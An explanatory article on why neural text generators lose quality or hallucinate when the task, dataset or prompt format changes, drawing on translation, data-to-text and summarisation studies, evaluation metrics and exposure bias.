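# Why neural text generators break when the task, dataset or prompt changes slightly

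## What is a text generator, and what counts as a small change or a collapse?

A neural text generator is a neural network that takes an input, such as a table of weather readings, a news article or a user's instruction, and writes text one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time. Many such generators write well on data that resemble their training data and badly on anything else. Ehud Reiter, who has worked on computer-written text since 1990, described this problem in *chatGPT*, a blog post from December 2022, a month after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Over the years he had downloaded several models he had read about in papers, and the quality of their text collapsed when he made even small adaptations for his own use case and dataset. ChatGPT looked different to him because it handled a huge range of the tasks people gave it far better than any other neural system he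 had seen.

Reiter is describing his experience as an expert, not an experiment, and his post doesn't name the models, describe the adaptations or give any scores. He also co-founded a company that built rule-based generators, the older rival of the neural kind, though his praise for ChatGPT suggests he isn't simply partisan. His remark combines four claims that need separate evidence: a small change does large damage, the damage is a collapse and not just a decline, this is true of such models in general and not only the few he tried, and chat models largely escape it. He did not claim that ChatGPT was accurate, and in the same post he called accuracy a huge unsolved problem. A model can therefore be robust in his sense and still get its facts wrong.

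### How a generator writes

A generator does not compute a sentence in one go. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes the loop, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, a procedure called the decoder selects one, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities at each step. With *x* for the input and *y*₁ to *y*_T for the output tokens:

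$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

If the four tokens of a short sentence have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the probability of the sentence is their product, 0.324. Each token's probability depends on the input and on everything the model has already written, so a bad token early on changes the probabilities of all the later ones.

Developers usually train the network by maximum likelihood. They collect pairs of an input and a human-written output, then adjust the network's weights to make the product above as high as possible for those outputs. (In practice they minimise the sum of the negative logarithms, which has the same solution.) The objective covers only the training pairs, so it doesn't directly constrain the probabilities the network computes for an input unlike any in those pairs.

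The remaining part of a text generator is the decoder. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which makes the output repeatable but can miss a more probable sentence. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.30, although the best text starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search would find the text starting with B because it keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, recommends beam search for translation and summarisation, where the length of the output is fairly predictable, but not for dialogue or stories. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers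 of conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search.

Those systems draw the next token at random according to its probability, usually with some restriction. Top-*k* sampling draws from the *k* most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. A temperature setting sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed why the restriction matters. They asked GPT-2, OpenAI's model of that year, to continue a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, while unrestricted sampling produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They attributed the gibberish to tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together hold too much of the probability.

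Their warning concerns open-ended writing. Repetition is less of a problem when the input largely determines the output, as in the data-to-text work that interests Reiter. Still, a poor choice of decoder can spoil a text even when the input hasn't changed, so a fair test of a changed input has to keep the decoder the same.

### Three ways to make one

Reiter's textbook *Natural Language Generation* (2025) sorts neural generators by how developers build them. The oldest method is to train a network from scratch on one dataset, which takes a lot of data even for a modest task. For example, *The E2E Dataset* (2017) supplied 50,000 examples written by crowdworkers to teach a system to describe a restaurant in a sentence or so from about eight facts.

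The next way is fine-tuning, in which developers take a network already trained on a large body of internet text and train it further on pairs from their own task. Facebook built a system for answering weather questions by fine-tuning a pretrained model called BART on 25,000 pairs. According to Reiter, a few hundred pairs would have produced a working system with poorer output. He noted in 2022 that he had fewer than ten in most of his own projects, which helps explain why someone in his position would try to adapt a model that others had already trained.

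A network trained from scratch on one task and a pretrained network fine-tuned on one task both count here as fine-tuned generators. Both have learned, at least in their last stage of training, to map one kind of input to one kind of output, and that similarity matters for his complaint.

Prompting needs no further training. The user writes a request, adds the data and perhaps five or ten examples, and a general-purpose model responds. Early pretrained models were sensitive to how the prompt was written. In an example from Reiter, an early version of BLOOM, an open model, gave the French for "red" when the prompt was laid out like a bilingual word list. When he asked it to translate the word, it wrote a paragraph concluding that no unique translation exists. To fix this, developers train the pretrained model on many tasks, each written as an instruction with a suitable response, and usually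 then on people's judgements of its answers. The result is an instruction-tuned chat model, and ChatGPT is the best-known example.

### What counts as a small change

The changes that trip up a generator come in three kinds: a new task, a new dataset and a new prompt.

A change of task changes what counts as a good output. For example, CNN/DailyMail and XSum are two standard collections of news articles with summaries, but the summaries are three or four sentences long in CNN/DailyMail and one sentence long in XSum (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022, *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*). A summariser fine-tuned on XSum takes only the article as input, so a user who wants a paragraph has no obvious way to ask for one. With a chat model, the user can state the desired length in the prompt.

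When the dataset changes, the task stays the same but the material differs, for instance astronauts instead of restaurants. An input in the restaurant data is a list of attributes and values, such as the name The Vaults, the type pub and the customer rating 5 out of 5. The matching text, quoted in *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026), begins "The Vaults pub near Café Adriatic has a 5 star rating." WebNLG, another standard dataset, includes astronauts among its subjects, and its inputs are triples of subject, relation and object. *Data-to-Text Bilingual Generation* (2023) gives the example `Alan_Bean | birthPlace | Wheeler,_Texas`, which becomes "Alan Bean is born in Wheeler, Texas". Both tasks involve putting facts into a sentence, but the subject and the input format differ, so if a restaurant generator fails on astronauts, either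 could be the reason. Researchers can use WebNLG alone to change the subject without changing the format, because five of its 15 subject areas occur only in the test set, according to *Neural data-to-text generation* (2019).

When only the prompt's format changes, the right answer stays the same. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, treat colons, spaces and line breaks as interchangeable ways to separate a label from the text that follows it. For example, one version of a prompt puts the passage on the same line as the label "Passage:", while another drops the colon and starts the passage on a new line. Both versions mean the same thing to a reader, but the network receives a different sequence of tokens. They measure the effect by the spread, which is the difference between a model's best and worst scores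 over a set of equivalent formats.

Holding a generator to the same standard in all three cases would be unfair. Any drop in quality from swapping a colon in the prompt is a defect. Some drop on a new subject is not surprising, because the model has to use names and relations that were rare or absent in its training data. A summariser that writes one sentence when the user wanted four is doing what its developers trained it to do.

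"Small" is also a human judgement, and it can mislead. The makers of XSum built their dataset automatically by cutting the first sentence from each BBC article and using it as the summary of the rest. BRIO, a fine-tuned summariser with the best published scores of its time, therefore learned from articles without their first sentence. Goyal and colleagues gave it complete articles, as any real user would. These inputs differed from the training data by one sentence that no human reader would have found odd, but for around 30% of them BRIO's output was very low quality. Its summary of a story about a delayed school campus in Omagh was "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus".

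### Decline, collapse and two ways to fail

That "summary" is a fair example of collapse, a loss of quality so large that the text no longer serves its purpose. A decline leaves the text worse but usable. The boundary between them depends on what the text is for rather than on a score. A pilot can't use a forecast with the wrong wind speeds, however well written it is, but most people can use a clumsy one that gets them right.

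The BRIO case also shows how an average can hide a collapse. If 30% of outputs are useless and the rest are fine, the mean score falls moderately and looks like a decline. In the June 2023 post *LLMs and Data-to-text*, Reiter wrote that large language models did very well on average test-set performance in tasks like E2E and WebNLG, but that in real use their text must be accurate and safe even when users do things no developer anticipated.

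A text can fail in its language or in its content. The repeated university name in Holtzman and colleagues' example is a loss of fluency, which is easy to see. A loss of faithfulness to the input is harder to spot because the sentences may read perfectly well. Reiter once gave ChatGPT made-up figures for wind, rain and temperature, and its summary said the day appeared to be sunny, although the figures included nothing about cloud. This is a hallucination, meaning output that is at least partly fluent but not supported by the input. In *Natural Language Generation*, an overview of the field, van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) observe that rule-based systems tend to be correct but somewhat stilted, while neural systems tend to be fluent but are sometimes wrong.

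People also write text that doesn't match the input, and their errors end up in the datasets. For a pub listed with "English" food and "cheap" prices, one E2E crowdworker described delicious Tuscan beef for £10.50.

### Measuring the damage

The most direct measure is to ask people to rate the texts, typically on a five-point scale for fluency and for adequacy, which means how correctly and completely a text conveys the content of the input. van Miltenburg and Lin regard human evaluation as the gold standard, but it is slow and expensive, and other researchers cannot always reproduce the results.

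Most papers therefore also report automatic scores that compare the output with a human-written reference text. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, looks at the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big)$$

Here *p*ₙ is that share for sequences of *n* words, and BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, instead measures how much of the reference appears in the output. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

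Neither score measures whether the output is true. Suppose the reference is "Alan Bean is born in Wheeler, Texas". The output "Wheeler, Texas is the birthplace of Alan Bean" is correct, and it shares five of its eight words and two of its seven word pairs with the reference. The output "Alan Bean is born in Houston, Texas" is false but overlaps more with the reference, sharing six of its seven words and four of its six word pairs.

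This matters a lot when comparing fine-tuned generators with chat models. A fine-tuned generator has learned the style of the references along with the task. A model that has never seen them may write an equally good text in other words and score lower. Goyal and colleagues found a large effect of this sort when they compared BRIO with an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. On XSum's test articles, BRIO scored 41.0 on ROUGE-L and GPT-3 scored 20.6. But when people judged summaries of recent BBC articles, the majority vote put GPT-3 first for 57% of the articles and BRIO first for 20%. The scores and votes come from different sets of articles, and all three judges agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the BBC articles, but the gap is too wide for either fact to explain it.

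A third model in the same study, T0, is an instruction-tuned model whose training included three of the four summary datasets. It outscored GPT-3 on ROUGE for those three and fell behind it on the fourth. The likely cause, which *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning* (2023) also gives, is that most metrics reward imitation of the references. So when a generator's BLEU or ROUGE drops on a new dataset, the text may have become worse, or it may just have kept a style that the new references do not share. Telling which requires human ratings or a check of the output against the input.

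Style isn't a problem in tasks with a single right answer, but the scoring rule can still decide the result. In one of Sclar and colleagues' classification tasks, the prompt labelled its fields "passage" and "answer", with or without a colon. Removing the colons raised accuracy from 4% to 83% when they scored whichever valid answer the model gave the highest probability, but lowered it from 61% to 33% when they scored the text the model wrote.

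## How far does quality fall when a generator meets data unlike its training set?

The measured loss in quality ranges from almost none to almost total, depending on the task, the generator's design and how much the new data differ from the training data. To measure it, researchers train a generator on one dataset, then compare its scores on unused examples from that dataset with its scores on examples from other datasets. A good experiment also includes a control that shows how well a generator with suitable training can do on the new data, because a low score may just mean that the new texts are hard.

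### Translation

In translation the source sentence fixes most of what a correct output can contain, so a fall in BLEU is less likely to come from a mere difference in style than it is in summarisation. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English system on 1.1 million sentence pairs of medical text and tested it on 2,000 pairs from each of five domains. The system was a Transformer, the network design behind most current text generators. On the same medical data they trained a statistical system of the older kind, which pieces a translation together from short phrases and has to account for every part of the source sentence. As a control, they also trained a Transformer on all five domains. The BLEU scores were:

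| Test text | Statistical, medical training | Neural, medical training | Neural, training on all five domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 58.4 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| Law | 19.8 | 25.3 | 62.3 |
| Software | 21.4 | 17.1 | 44.7 |
| Film subtitles | 4.7 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Koran | 1.4 | 1.1 | 15.9 |
| Average without medical | 11.8 | 11.7 | 35.4 |

The neural system's score fell from 61.5 on medical text to an average of 11.7 on other text. Müller and colleagues take the control's average of 35.4 to show that the other texts were not simply harder to translate. This is clearly right for law, where the control did as well as on medical text, but only partly right for subtitles and the Koran, where even a system trained on such text scored below 20. The fairest measure of the damage is therefore the gap between the last two columns. On law and software, the medical system scored about 40% of what it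 would have scored with suitable training, compared with 18% on subtitles and 7% on the Koran.

The control had about 3.7 million training pairs, more than three times as many as the medical system, so some of its advantage could come from volume. But the extra data did not improve its score on medical text, which suggests the kind of data mattered more than the amount.

Unknown words may explain part of the drop in quality, but they can't explain all of it. Only 2.4% of the words in the medical test set were missing from the medical training data, compared with 18% to 20% in the software, subtitle and Koran sets. The software set had the largest share of unknown words, yet scores on it were far higher than on the subtitle or Koran sets.

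Müller and colleagues found a similar fall in a second language pair, German to Romansh, a Swiss language with around 40,000 native speakers. A system trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, mostly legal text and government press releases, scored 52.5 on similar text and 18.9 on blog posts. Small languages often have translated text from only one or two domains, so their speakers can't avoid the problem by collecting more varied data.

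On average, the statistical and neural systems did equally badly outside medicine, but they failed in different ways. In two examples, the neural system produced text that would fit in a medical document but did not match the source. Its translation of the German sentence "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it") began "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment". Another source sentence said that Turkey's production of something was 1.3% of China's, and the output was "1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell", a type of cell that drug makers use.

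To count such cases, the study's main author read 100 random sentences per domain from each system without knowing which system had produced them. Human translations were mixed in as a check. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent:

| Translator | Medical text | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Neural system | 2% | 35% |
| Statistical system | 1% | 4% |
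| Human | 2% | 2% |

One person made all these judgements, and a second reader might have drawn the line for "partly fluent" elsewhere, so the 35% is approximate. The gap between 35% and 4% is far too wide to be an accident of sampling, though. The statistical system mostly produced broken English instead. On the Koran the annotator judged only 2% of its sentences fluent, against 36% for the neural system. This is what makes the neural failure worse in practice than the equal BLEU scores suggest. A reader who doesn't know German can see that a garbled sentence is wrong, but has no way of knowing that a sentence about kidney patients is. (Of the three remedies that Müller and colleagues checked by hand, the best brought the rate down only to 29%.)

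These systems learned to translate from scratch. Developers now usually start from a pretrained model, which has removed much of the loss. *EnSiTa* (2026), a benchmark for translation between three languages in several domains, includes both kinds. For a plain Transformer, the more the training and test domains differed, the lower the score (a correlation of -0.56). The correlation was much weaker for pretrained models. NLLB, Meta's multilingual translation model, lost the most on film subtitles, where it scored 60.4 after training on subtitles and 56.9 after training on the best of the other domains, a drop of about 6%. Training on a less suitable domain would lower the score further.

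Fine-tuning on a single domain can bring the large losses back. In *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026), a general translation model's score on a general test set fell from 33.9 BLEU to about 15 after adaptation to one domain, even with the two best ways of choosing its vocabulary. According to the survey *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (2025), large language models fine-tuned on sentence pairs also stop generalising well to unseen domains and begin to resemble older translation systems. The survey adds that standard metrics alone do not readily reveal the damage. The brittleness that Müller and colleagues measured is no longer typical of translation models in general, but narrow training still produces it.

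### Turning facts into text

In *Neural data-to-text generation*, Castro Ferreira and colleagues compared two designs on WebNLG, which has five subjects that occur only in the test set. In an end-to-end generator, one network reads the triples and writes the text. A pipeline does the job in five steps: ordering the facts, dividing them into sentences, choosing a template with gaps for the names, filling the gaps, and correcting the verbs and articles. The team built each design twice, once with a Transformer and once with a GRU, an older kind of network that reads its input one token at a time.

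Every system received the dataset's four facts about the musician Ace Wilder: born in Sweden, born in 1982, started as a solo singer, and works as a songwriter. Musicians were not among the subjects in the training data. The end-to-end Transformer wrote "Test pilot Elliot See was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis." This sentence is grammatical, but it is presumably about one of the astronauts in the training data. The end-to-end GRU began "The test pilot who was born in Willington, who was born in New York" and went on to describe the construction of a city.

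The pipelines did much better. One wrote "Ace Wilder, born in Sweden, performs as Songwriter." and the other "Ace Wilder (born in Sweden) was Songwriter." Both texts are true, if clumsy, but they leave out the year of birth and the background as a solo singer, the two facts whose relations never occurred in training.

The scores over the whole test set show the same contrast. The table also gives crowdworkers' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how clearly each text expressed the data.

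| System | BLEU, seen subjects | BLEU, unseen subjects | Meaning, seen | Meaning, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end GRU | 57.2 | 6.3 | 5.21 | 3.03 |
| End-to-end Transformer | 50.8 | 5.9 | 5.15 | 3.81 |
| Pipeline, GRU | 55.8 | 38.6 | 5.48 | 4.67 |
| Pipeline, Transformer | 56.4 | 38.9 | 5.49 | 3.64 |
| Pipeline, random choices | 41.7 | 41.5 | 4.73 | 3.86 |
| Melbourne | 54.5 | 33.3 | 5.33 | 4.15 |
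| UPF-FORGe | 40.9 | 35.7 | 5.35 | 5.24 |
| Human writers | n/a | n/a | 5.80 | 5.63 |

The end-to-end generators lost almost nine tenths of their BLEU score on unfamiliar data, while the pipelines lost less than a third. ADAPT, a separate end-to-end system entered in the 2017 WebNLG competition, fell from 60.6 to 10.5, so the drop was not limited to the two networks that Castro Ferreira and colleagues trained.

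The pipelines used hand-written rules as well as networks, so their better results don't show that networks generalise better when developers split the task into steps. When a name had not occurred in training, a rule copied it from the input and replaced the underscores with spaces, whereas the end-to-end networks had to produce every name themselves. Other rules in the pipelines handled dates and numbers.

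Castro Ferreira and colleagues also tested each step separately, and the results suggest that the help mattered a great deal. Their network for naming things produced the right expression 70% of the time on seen subjects but only 7% of the time on unseen ones. Copying the name was right half the time on unseen subjects. The networks that ordered the facts fell from 56% correct on seen subjects to about 10% on unseen ones, where a random order was correct 35% of the time. The pipeline's neural parts were therefore just as brittle as the end-to-end networks. The highest BLEU score of all on unseen subjects went to a pipeline that ordered the facts, divided the sentences and picked its templates at random, and always copied the names.

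The Melbourne system, another competition entrant, provides similar evidence. It uses one neural network for everything except the names, which it replaces with placeholders and puts back afterwards. It lost 21 points, while the end-to-end GRU lost 51. A large part of the GRU's drop most likely comes from having to write names it has never seen. This is useful for someone in Reiter's position because a new dataset nearly always brings new names, and copying a name takes one line of code.

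Human ratings only partly agree with the BLEU scores. They confirm that the end-to-end GRU collapsed and that the GRU pipeline held up fairly well. But the Transformer pipeline, which scored 38.9 BLEU on unseen subjects, was rated slightly lower for meaning than the end-to-end Transformer, which scored 5.9. The difference in ratings isn't statistically significant, and 35 raters judged 60 texts each, so most texts had only one rating. Even so, a lead of 33 BLEU points came with no detectable gain in the ratings for meaning. BLEU probably gives a lot of credit for copied names, even when the text omits the facts around them or gets them wrong.

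Fluency ratings also dropped on unseen subjects, from 5.40 to 3.45 for the end-to-end GRU and from 5.38 to 4.32 for the end-to-end Transformer. So some failures, unlike the pharmacokinetic example, were not fluent, and a reader would have spotted them at once. Two of the researchers also checked 75 texts from each system, covering seen and unseen subjects, for facts that were not in the input. They found such facts in 41% and 53% of the texts from the two end-to-end systems, compared with 1% and 8% for the two neural pipelines. The rate for human-written texts was 12%, higher than for either pipeline.

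UPF-FORGe, a rule-based system, had the best ratings on unseen subjects apart from the human writers, and its ratings there were barely lower than on seen subjects. However, its developers knew all 15 subjects when they wrote the rules, so none was new to the system. Its result shows how well good rules can work on subjects they were written for, but not how the system would handle a subject its developers hadn't planned for.

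All the neural systems in the table learned from WebNLG alone. Mille, Dhole and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets*, fine-tuned four sizes of mT5, a multilingual pretrained model from Google, on the English data. The smallest, with 300 million parameters, scored 65.4 BLEU on the validation set and 35.1 on the test set, which includes relations and names missing from the training data. The largest, with 3.7 billion parameters, went from 65.2 to 49.1. Pretraining and size evidently reduce the drop, but the largest model still lost about a quarter of its score. The four sizes scored within about a point of one another on the validation set, so nobody could have predicted from those scores which would do best on the test set.

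A dataset of Czech restaurant descriptions gave the opposite result. The second-smallest mT5 scored higher on the test set (19.3) than on the validation set (17.1). Mille and colleagues found that the Czech test set has no restaurant names or addresses that are new to the model, so it can't reveal whether the model is brittle.

### Summarisation

Summaries are harder to judge because the style of summary differs between datasets. In the broadest comparison, *CDEvalSumm*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained 11 summarisers on each of five datasets and tested every trained system on all five. Two of the datasets contained news articles (CNN/DailyMail and XSum), and the other three contained medical papers, patents and Reddit posts. Five of the summarisers were extractive, meaning they pick sentences out of the document, and six were abstractive, meaning they write their own.

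To compare the systems, Chen and colleagues defined a measure called stableness. If *U*ᵢⱼ is the ROUGE score of a system trained on dataset *i* and tested on dataset *j*, and there are *N* datasets, then:

$$\text{stableness}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{U_{ij}}{U_{jj}}\times 100\%$$

Each fraction compares a system trained on another dataset with the same system trained on the test dataset. This provides a control, for which the translation study needed a separate system. Abstractive summarisers averaged 62% to 74%, and extractive ones 87% to 99%. These averages are slightly too high because they include the five cases where the training and test datasets are the same, which always count as 100%. Without those cases, abstractive summarisers kept 53% to 67% of their score on a new dataset, and extractive ones kept 84% to 99%.

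That difference was large enough to reverse a ranking. BART, the best abstractive system, averaged 42.9 on ROUGE-1 (which counts shared single words) when tested on the dataset it had trained on, while the best extractive system averaged 34.9. On datasets they had not trained on, BART fell to 28.9 and the extractive system to 31.6. Someone using the usual published scores to choose a summariser for new material would have picked BART, which was the worse choice, at least by ROUGE-1.

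Extractive systems have an advantage here, because a sentence copied from the document is correct English and normally true to its source, wherever the document comes from. But steady performance isn't necessarily good performance. The steadiest system, at 99%, scored 40.8 on CNN/DailyMail and 15.7 on XSum, about the same as simply taking the opening sentences of each article (40.3 and 16.4). The system had apparently learned little more than to copy the beginning, so its performance had little room to fall when the dataset changed.

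ROUGE alone can't show how much of the abstractive systems' loss is a loss of quality, but Chen and colleagues also ran an automatic checker that estimates what share of a summary's sentences are consistent with the article. On XSum's articles, a BART trained on XSum scored 24.7% and a BART trained on CNN/DailyMail scored 77.9%. The likely reason is that a model trained on CNN/DailyMail learns to stay close to the article, while XSum's one-sentence summaries often contain things the rest of the article doesn't. The checker sometimes wrongly rejected sentences that an extractive system had copied word for word, but the gap is very large. A mismatch between training and test data can evidently do some good when a model would learn a bad habit from matching data.

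More recent work supports the idea that style accounts for much of the drop. DeLucia and Dredze (2025), in *Can one size fit all?*, tested multi-document summarisers on collections of news, scientific papers and Reddit discussions. They fine-tuned three summarisers on each collection separately. They also prompted Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction-tuned chat model from Meta, with one example from a collection instead of training it. When the training data or example came from news and the test data did not, ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with the reference summary, fell by 51% on average across the four systems. Fluency fell by only 2% and consistency with the documents by 7%, while a relevance score that compares the whole summary with the reference rose by 2%.

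Given a Reddit discussion, a summariser trained on news pulled out quotations as a reporter would, and one trained on scientific papers inserted citations. Neither output resembled the summaries people had written for the discussion. DeLucia and Dredze conclude that how well a system transferred depended more on differences in style than on differences in subject.

The change in scores also depended on the direction of the move. ROUGE-1 fell by only 9% when systems moved from Reddit discussions to the other two collections, and it rose by 6% when they moved from scientific papers. However, summarisers of scientific papers scored low on their original collection, so their scores had little room to fall. Across all the moves, the three fine-tuned systems lost between 19% and 32% of their ROUGE-1, while Llama gained 7%. Llama's scores also had less room to fall, because they were lower than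 those of the other systems on the original collections.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the reassuring scores for fluency and consistency. DeLucia and Dredze did not ask people to rate anything, and the scores come from UniEval, an evaluator trained on news summaries. Human-written news summaries scored 0.92 for fluency and 0.80 for coherence, but human-written scientific summaries scored only 0.66 and 0.43. People's scientific prose is surely not that incoherent. Like the generators, UniEval is a neural network applied to data unlike its training set, so its scores for text outside the news may be wrong in either direction.

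*Can Smaller LLMs do better?* (2025) compares small language models fitted with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained for a particular kind of text. Adapters from the right domain and adapters from other domains got largely comparable automatic scores. Two experts in each domain also compared the summaries. They rated those made with adapters from other domains as equally good or better in only 10% of cases for news and 12% for science, but in 40% for medicine and 64% for law. These percentages are rough because each domain had only two judges, but for news and science at least, they point to a loss of quality that the automatic scores did not reflect.

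Researchers can also hold style constant by keeping the publication and changing the news. Mille and colleagues collected articles about COVID-19 and their summaries with the same scripts that had built the news summarisation dataset XSum and the German and Spanish parts of another, MLSum. The original datasets predate the pandemic, so the generators had never trained on an article about it. The scores of the fine-tuned mT5 models fell by almost 40% in all three cases. The drop may partly reflect unusually high scores on the ordinary test sets, which Mille and colleagues note may overlap with the training data. Even so, it is hard to attribute the result to style. Users cannot avoid this kind of change, because a news summariser always works on articles written after its training.

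A new dataset doesn't have to cause trouble if it is similar to the training data. *Automatic Generation of Titles for Research Papers Using Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote titles for papers from a 2024 computational linguistics conference. PEGASUS-large, a summarisation model fine-tuned on other computer science papers, scored highest on nearly every metric without training on papers from that conference. Both sets of papers come from computer science, and their titles follow similar conventions.

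### Small edits to familiar inputs

New subjects and styles are fairly big changes. Reiter complained about small ones, and the closest controlled test of those also comes from Mille and colleagues. They built 80 test sets for GEM, a collection of generation tasks that includes E2E, WebNLG and XSum. For some, they took about 500 ordinary test examples and edited the inputs in a way that shouldn't affect how well a competent writer could do the task. Since each edited input has an unedited original, any change in the average score comes from the edit.

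For tasks that start from data, they shuffled the order of the facts. In English WebNLG they also replaced numbers with random ones of the same kind, so 54 might become anything from 0 to 100. For tasks that start from English text, they introduced typing errors at two rates (such as "chesp" for "cheap"), removed the final punctuation mark, or translated the text into German and back.

Every kind of edit significantly lowered scores on all but one measure of quality. These losses are defects, because a person would barely notice a missing full stop and the facts in a WebNLG input have no proper order. The losses also occurred in models pretrained on a large body of text before fine-tuning, so this sensitivity is not limited to small networks trained from scratch.

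It is less certain how shuffled inputs affect the model internally. Mille and colleagues observed that the output used a wider vocabulary and, in their main analysis, overlapped less with the expected text. They suggest that the model was relying more on general patterns of English and perhaps ignoring the input, much as the medical translator did. But in the fuller results for shuffling and typing errors, the overlap often went up, which they read as a sign of more copying from the input. The model may ignore the input in some tasks and copy more of it in others.

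Some of the measured loss may also be harmless. If a model follows the order of its input facts, shuffling them changes the order of the text, which can be just as good but match the reference less closely. Translating a sentence into German and back sometimes changes its meaning, and the output should then change too. Only BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity in meaning, did not fall consistently. Mille and colleagues think this could be because it was trained on similar edits, but it would also fit if the outputs had changed more in wording than in meaning.

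The tests with altered numbers are the closest to Reiter's work on weather reports, since tomorrow's weather table is today's with different figures. Word-matching scores help least on these tests, because a wrong wind speed changes only one word.

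## What goes wrong inside a model when its output stops matching the input?

When a generator writes about kidney patients instead of translating a remark about subtlety, it still works mechanically, but the input has lost most of its influence on the next token. Each new token now depends mainly on the text already written.

### From an unfamiliar input to unrelated text

In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained a German-to-English Transformer on the medical data that Müller and colleagues had used. They then gave it a line from the Koran, "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner", which tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. The model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines."

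The network has two halves. One turns each token of the source sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context, and the other generates the translation. At each step, the second half uses attention, which computes a weighted sum of those vectors. The two halves were trained to work together, but only on medical sentences. "Ableugner" (denier) is an unlikely word in a drug leaflet, so its vector probably contained nothing the second half could use. "Nicht" (not) was familiar, and "Do not" is a reasonable way to start translating it. After that, the translation so far was the best remaining guide to the next token, and leaflets often follow "Do not" with a warning about driving. Once the output contained "drive", the source sentence had little effect on the rest of the translation.

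That is a reconstruction of one case, but researchers have measured parts of the process. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, traced how much each token contributes to a prediction in English-to-French Transformers. Their method takes the score of the predicted token and passes it back through the network layer by layer. At each layer it divides the score among the neurons that produced it, so the total never changes. In the end every source token and every token of the translation so far has a share *R* in the prediction at step *t*, and the shares add up to 1:

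$$R_t(\text{source})+R_t(\text{text so far})=1$$

The source sentence has all of the influence on the first token, because no translation has been written yet, and its share falls as the translation grows. Some of this decline is healthy, because a longer translation leaves less doubt about which source words come next and more grammar to keep consistent. Voita and colleagues replaced the start of the translation with the start of an unrelated sentence. The source's share of the influence on the next token dropped sharply, even when they used only one unrelated token.

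Whether a generator read its own writing made no difference to this problem. The source contributed more when the network continued its own translations than when it continued human ones, perhaps because its own translations are simpler. The source's influence weakens when the text so far doesn't fit the source, whether the network or a person wrote it.

These tests used ordinary source sentences, so they confirm only the later part of the process, in which unrelated text makes the next token depend less on the input. There is less evidence for the earlier part, in which an unfamiliar input yields vectors the network can't use. Voita and colleagues cite earlier studies in which hallucinating translators put almost all their attention weight on punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker, which carry little of the sentence's content. We would expect this pattern if the vectors were unusable,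 but the hallucination could also cause it.

### How small errors add up

Maximum-likelihood training makes an early mistake more harmful because the network isn't trained to continue after one. During training, it predicts each token of a human-written output from the correct tokens before it. In use, it continues from tokens it generated itself, some of which may be wrong. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

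A simple calculation shows how much damage this could do. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the text away from anything familiar, and that the text never finds its way back. The probability that an output of *n* tokens stays on track is then

$$P(\text{on track})=(1-e)^n$$

If a network has a 1% risk of going wrong at each token, 37% of its 100-token outputs contain no errors. At a 5% risk, only 0.6% do. For 20-token outputs, the figures are 82% and 36%. If a new kind of input raises the risk per token from 1% to 5%, the network still gets 95% of its steps right, but hardly any long output is usable. This is one way a small change could make output quality collapse rather than just decline.

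*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) presents the 1% version as a well-known argument that such models must fail on long outputs, and rejects it because current large language models don't behave that way. The calculation assumes that every token carries the same risk, that errors are independent, and that a text never recovers from an error. The paper claims that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens and that the rest are almost safe. In a sentence about where an astronaut was born, the place name would be a key token and "in" would not. Concentrating the errors doesn't by itself make long texts more reliable, because for a given average risk, an error-free text is most likely when the risk is spread evenly. The decline becomes gentler only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which the paper also claims.

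Whether a wrong token ruins the output also depends on what counts as an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that if the output has to match a reference token for token, a single wrong token ruins it. If only the meaning matters, a token ruins the output only if the text can't reach the right meaning after it. A text about Alan Bean can begin with his birthplace, "Wheeler, Texas", instead of his name and still be correct. But if a text about the musician Ace Wilder begins "Test pilot Elliot See", it is already about the wrong person, and the rest of the text can't fix that.

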